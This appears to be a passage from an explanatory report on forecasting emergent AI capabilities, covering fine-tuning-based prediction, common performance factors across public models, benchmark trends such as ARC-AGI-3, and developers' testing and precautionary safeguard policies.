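Prediction is hardest, and most important for giving warning, when every existing model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got a signal from such models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, and at a still higher loss when they were trained on more examples.

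Snell and colleagues described performance as a flat line that bends upwards once the loss falls below some value *E*. They then fitted the position of the bend to the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E* = *k* (ln *D*)^*α* + *c*,

with *k*, *α* and *c* estimated from many fine-tuning runs. To predict when a model would succeed without fine-tuning, they reduced *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

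The researchers fitted this to snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss at the bend was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the better snapshots to see how early the prediction would have worked. On MMLU, it worked with models that had used 4.3 times less computation than the first one to succeed. The figure was 3.9 for school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

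An error of 0.1 in the loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved 0.16 per cent. They predicted that success would begin when the loss was 0.15 lower, which they estimated would require about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. In that part of the curve, a difference of 0.15 in the loss separates models that differ almost fivefold in size. The APPS forecast remains untested because testing it would require a larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same data.

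The method is also harder to apply to dangerous abilities, because it needs examples of the task, often several hundred, and somebody has to train models to do the thing they are worried about. But the fine-tuned models are informative even if the forecast fails. If a small model can do something dangerous after training on a few hundred examples, anyone able to fine-tune it can make it do the same.

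Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It may speed up a change inside the network or bring out an ability that the network already has but doesn't use. If the ability is already there, a better prompt might also reveal it, and the warning time would be shorter than calculated.

### Common factors across public models

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests, without training any models themselves, and looked for combinations of scores that would summarise the whole set. Three combinations accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation. The first, which roughly measures a model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent on its own. Within a family, this measure rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation, but families differed in how much ability they got for the same computation.

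A single family usually has three to five models, too few to show the shape of a steep curve. The factors put all the families on one scale, which gives dozens of points and makes it easier to study emergence. On four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the points followed a smooth S-shaped curve. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the performance of stronger ones much more accurately than forecasts based on computation did. For two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the cut-off between weaker and stronger models because so many of the weaker models were already close to perfect that prediction would have been trivial.

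They also published their formulas in May 2024. By September, 20 new models had appeared, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions for the emergent tasks were accurate. This is a better test than most forecasting studies offer, because nobody could have fitted the curves to the new models' results. A similar exercise on agent tasks, in which models choose actions over several rounds, correctly predicted GPT-4's performance from less capable models. It is weaker evidence because only one or two models were held back for each test.

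The forecasts start from a model's scores on standard tests, which an untrained model doesn't have. A developer would first have to predict those scores from earlier models in the same family, but there may be none if the new model comes from a new method. The approach is therefore most useful after training, for predicting a new model's score on an expensive test from its results on a few cheap ones. A 2025 refinement, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, allows for differences between families and between tests, and criticises a 2024 method for fitting so many separate coefficients that it predicted poorly.

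### An index and a single test

Progress looks steady or explosive depending on which scores one plots. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. The best model's score on this index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The top score was 150 in August 2025, for GPT-5, and 167 in September 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve easily. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. At its usual pace, the index would have risen by only six or seven points over those months.

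The two records don't conflict, because a steep rise on one test barely shows in an index that combines many. Even the ARC-AGI-3 scores look less abrupt if they are treated as probabilities and converted to odds of success, which rose from about 0.005 to 0.43 and then to 1.7. The odds roughly tripled every month, both before and after July. Three points are too few to establish a trend, but they don't show a change in the growth rate.

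The scores are even weaker evidence about the effect of scale. The March score belongs to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the September score to a model from a different company, with different training data and methods. Developers had also had months to prepare for this kind of puzzle. Scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7 per cent comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model, a gain of 37 percentage points with no change in scale. To attribute the rise since March to scale, researchers would need to test models of several sizes, trained in the same way, with one harness.

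The index also does not isolate the effect of model size, because its trend runs over time and mixes larger models with better methods. Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low.

### Testing without a reliable forecast

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by an international panel of experts, concludes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. It also concludes that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Being able to predict every test score would not solve this second problem.

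CSET uses an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to illustrate how hard such predictions can be. Teams with and without access to a language model spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, and experts scored the plans. The models of that time seemed to give no real help. It is hard to think of a continuous, easily run measure that RAND could have used to predict at what scale that result would change. Such studies are also slow, and this one came out almost a year after the release of GPT-4.

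Developers have responded partly by testing more often. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computation, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.) Whether a fourfold interval is short enough depends on how steeply scores rise with computation. Under the formula of Krajewski and colleagues, a model that scores 4 per cent at one test would score about 12 per cent at the next if *α* is 0.3, which leaves time to react, but 45 per cent if *α* is 1.

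Another response is to act before the evidence is conclusive. In February 2026 OpenAI applied the safeguards for its "High" level of cyber risk to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. In August it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", and on 1 September it confirmed that the model had. Such rules reduce the harm from a bad forecast because the developer can restrict a model without being sure that it has an ability. But someone still has to think to test for that ability. As CSET points out, a test can show that a model has an ability but rarely that it lacks one, because a better prompt or a new technique may reveal the ability after release.
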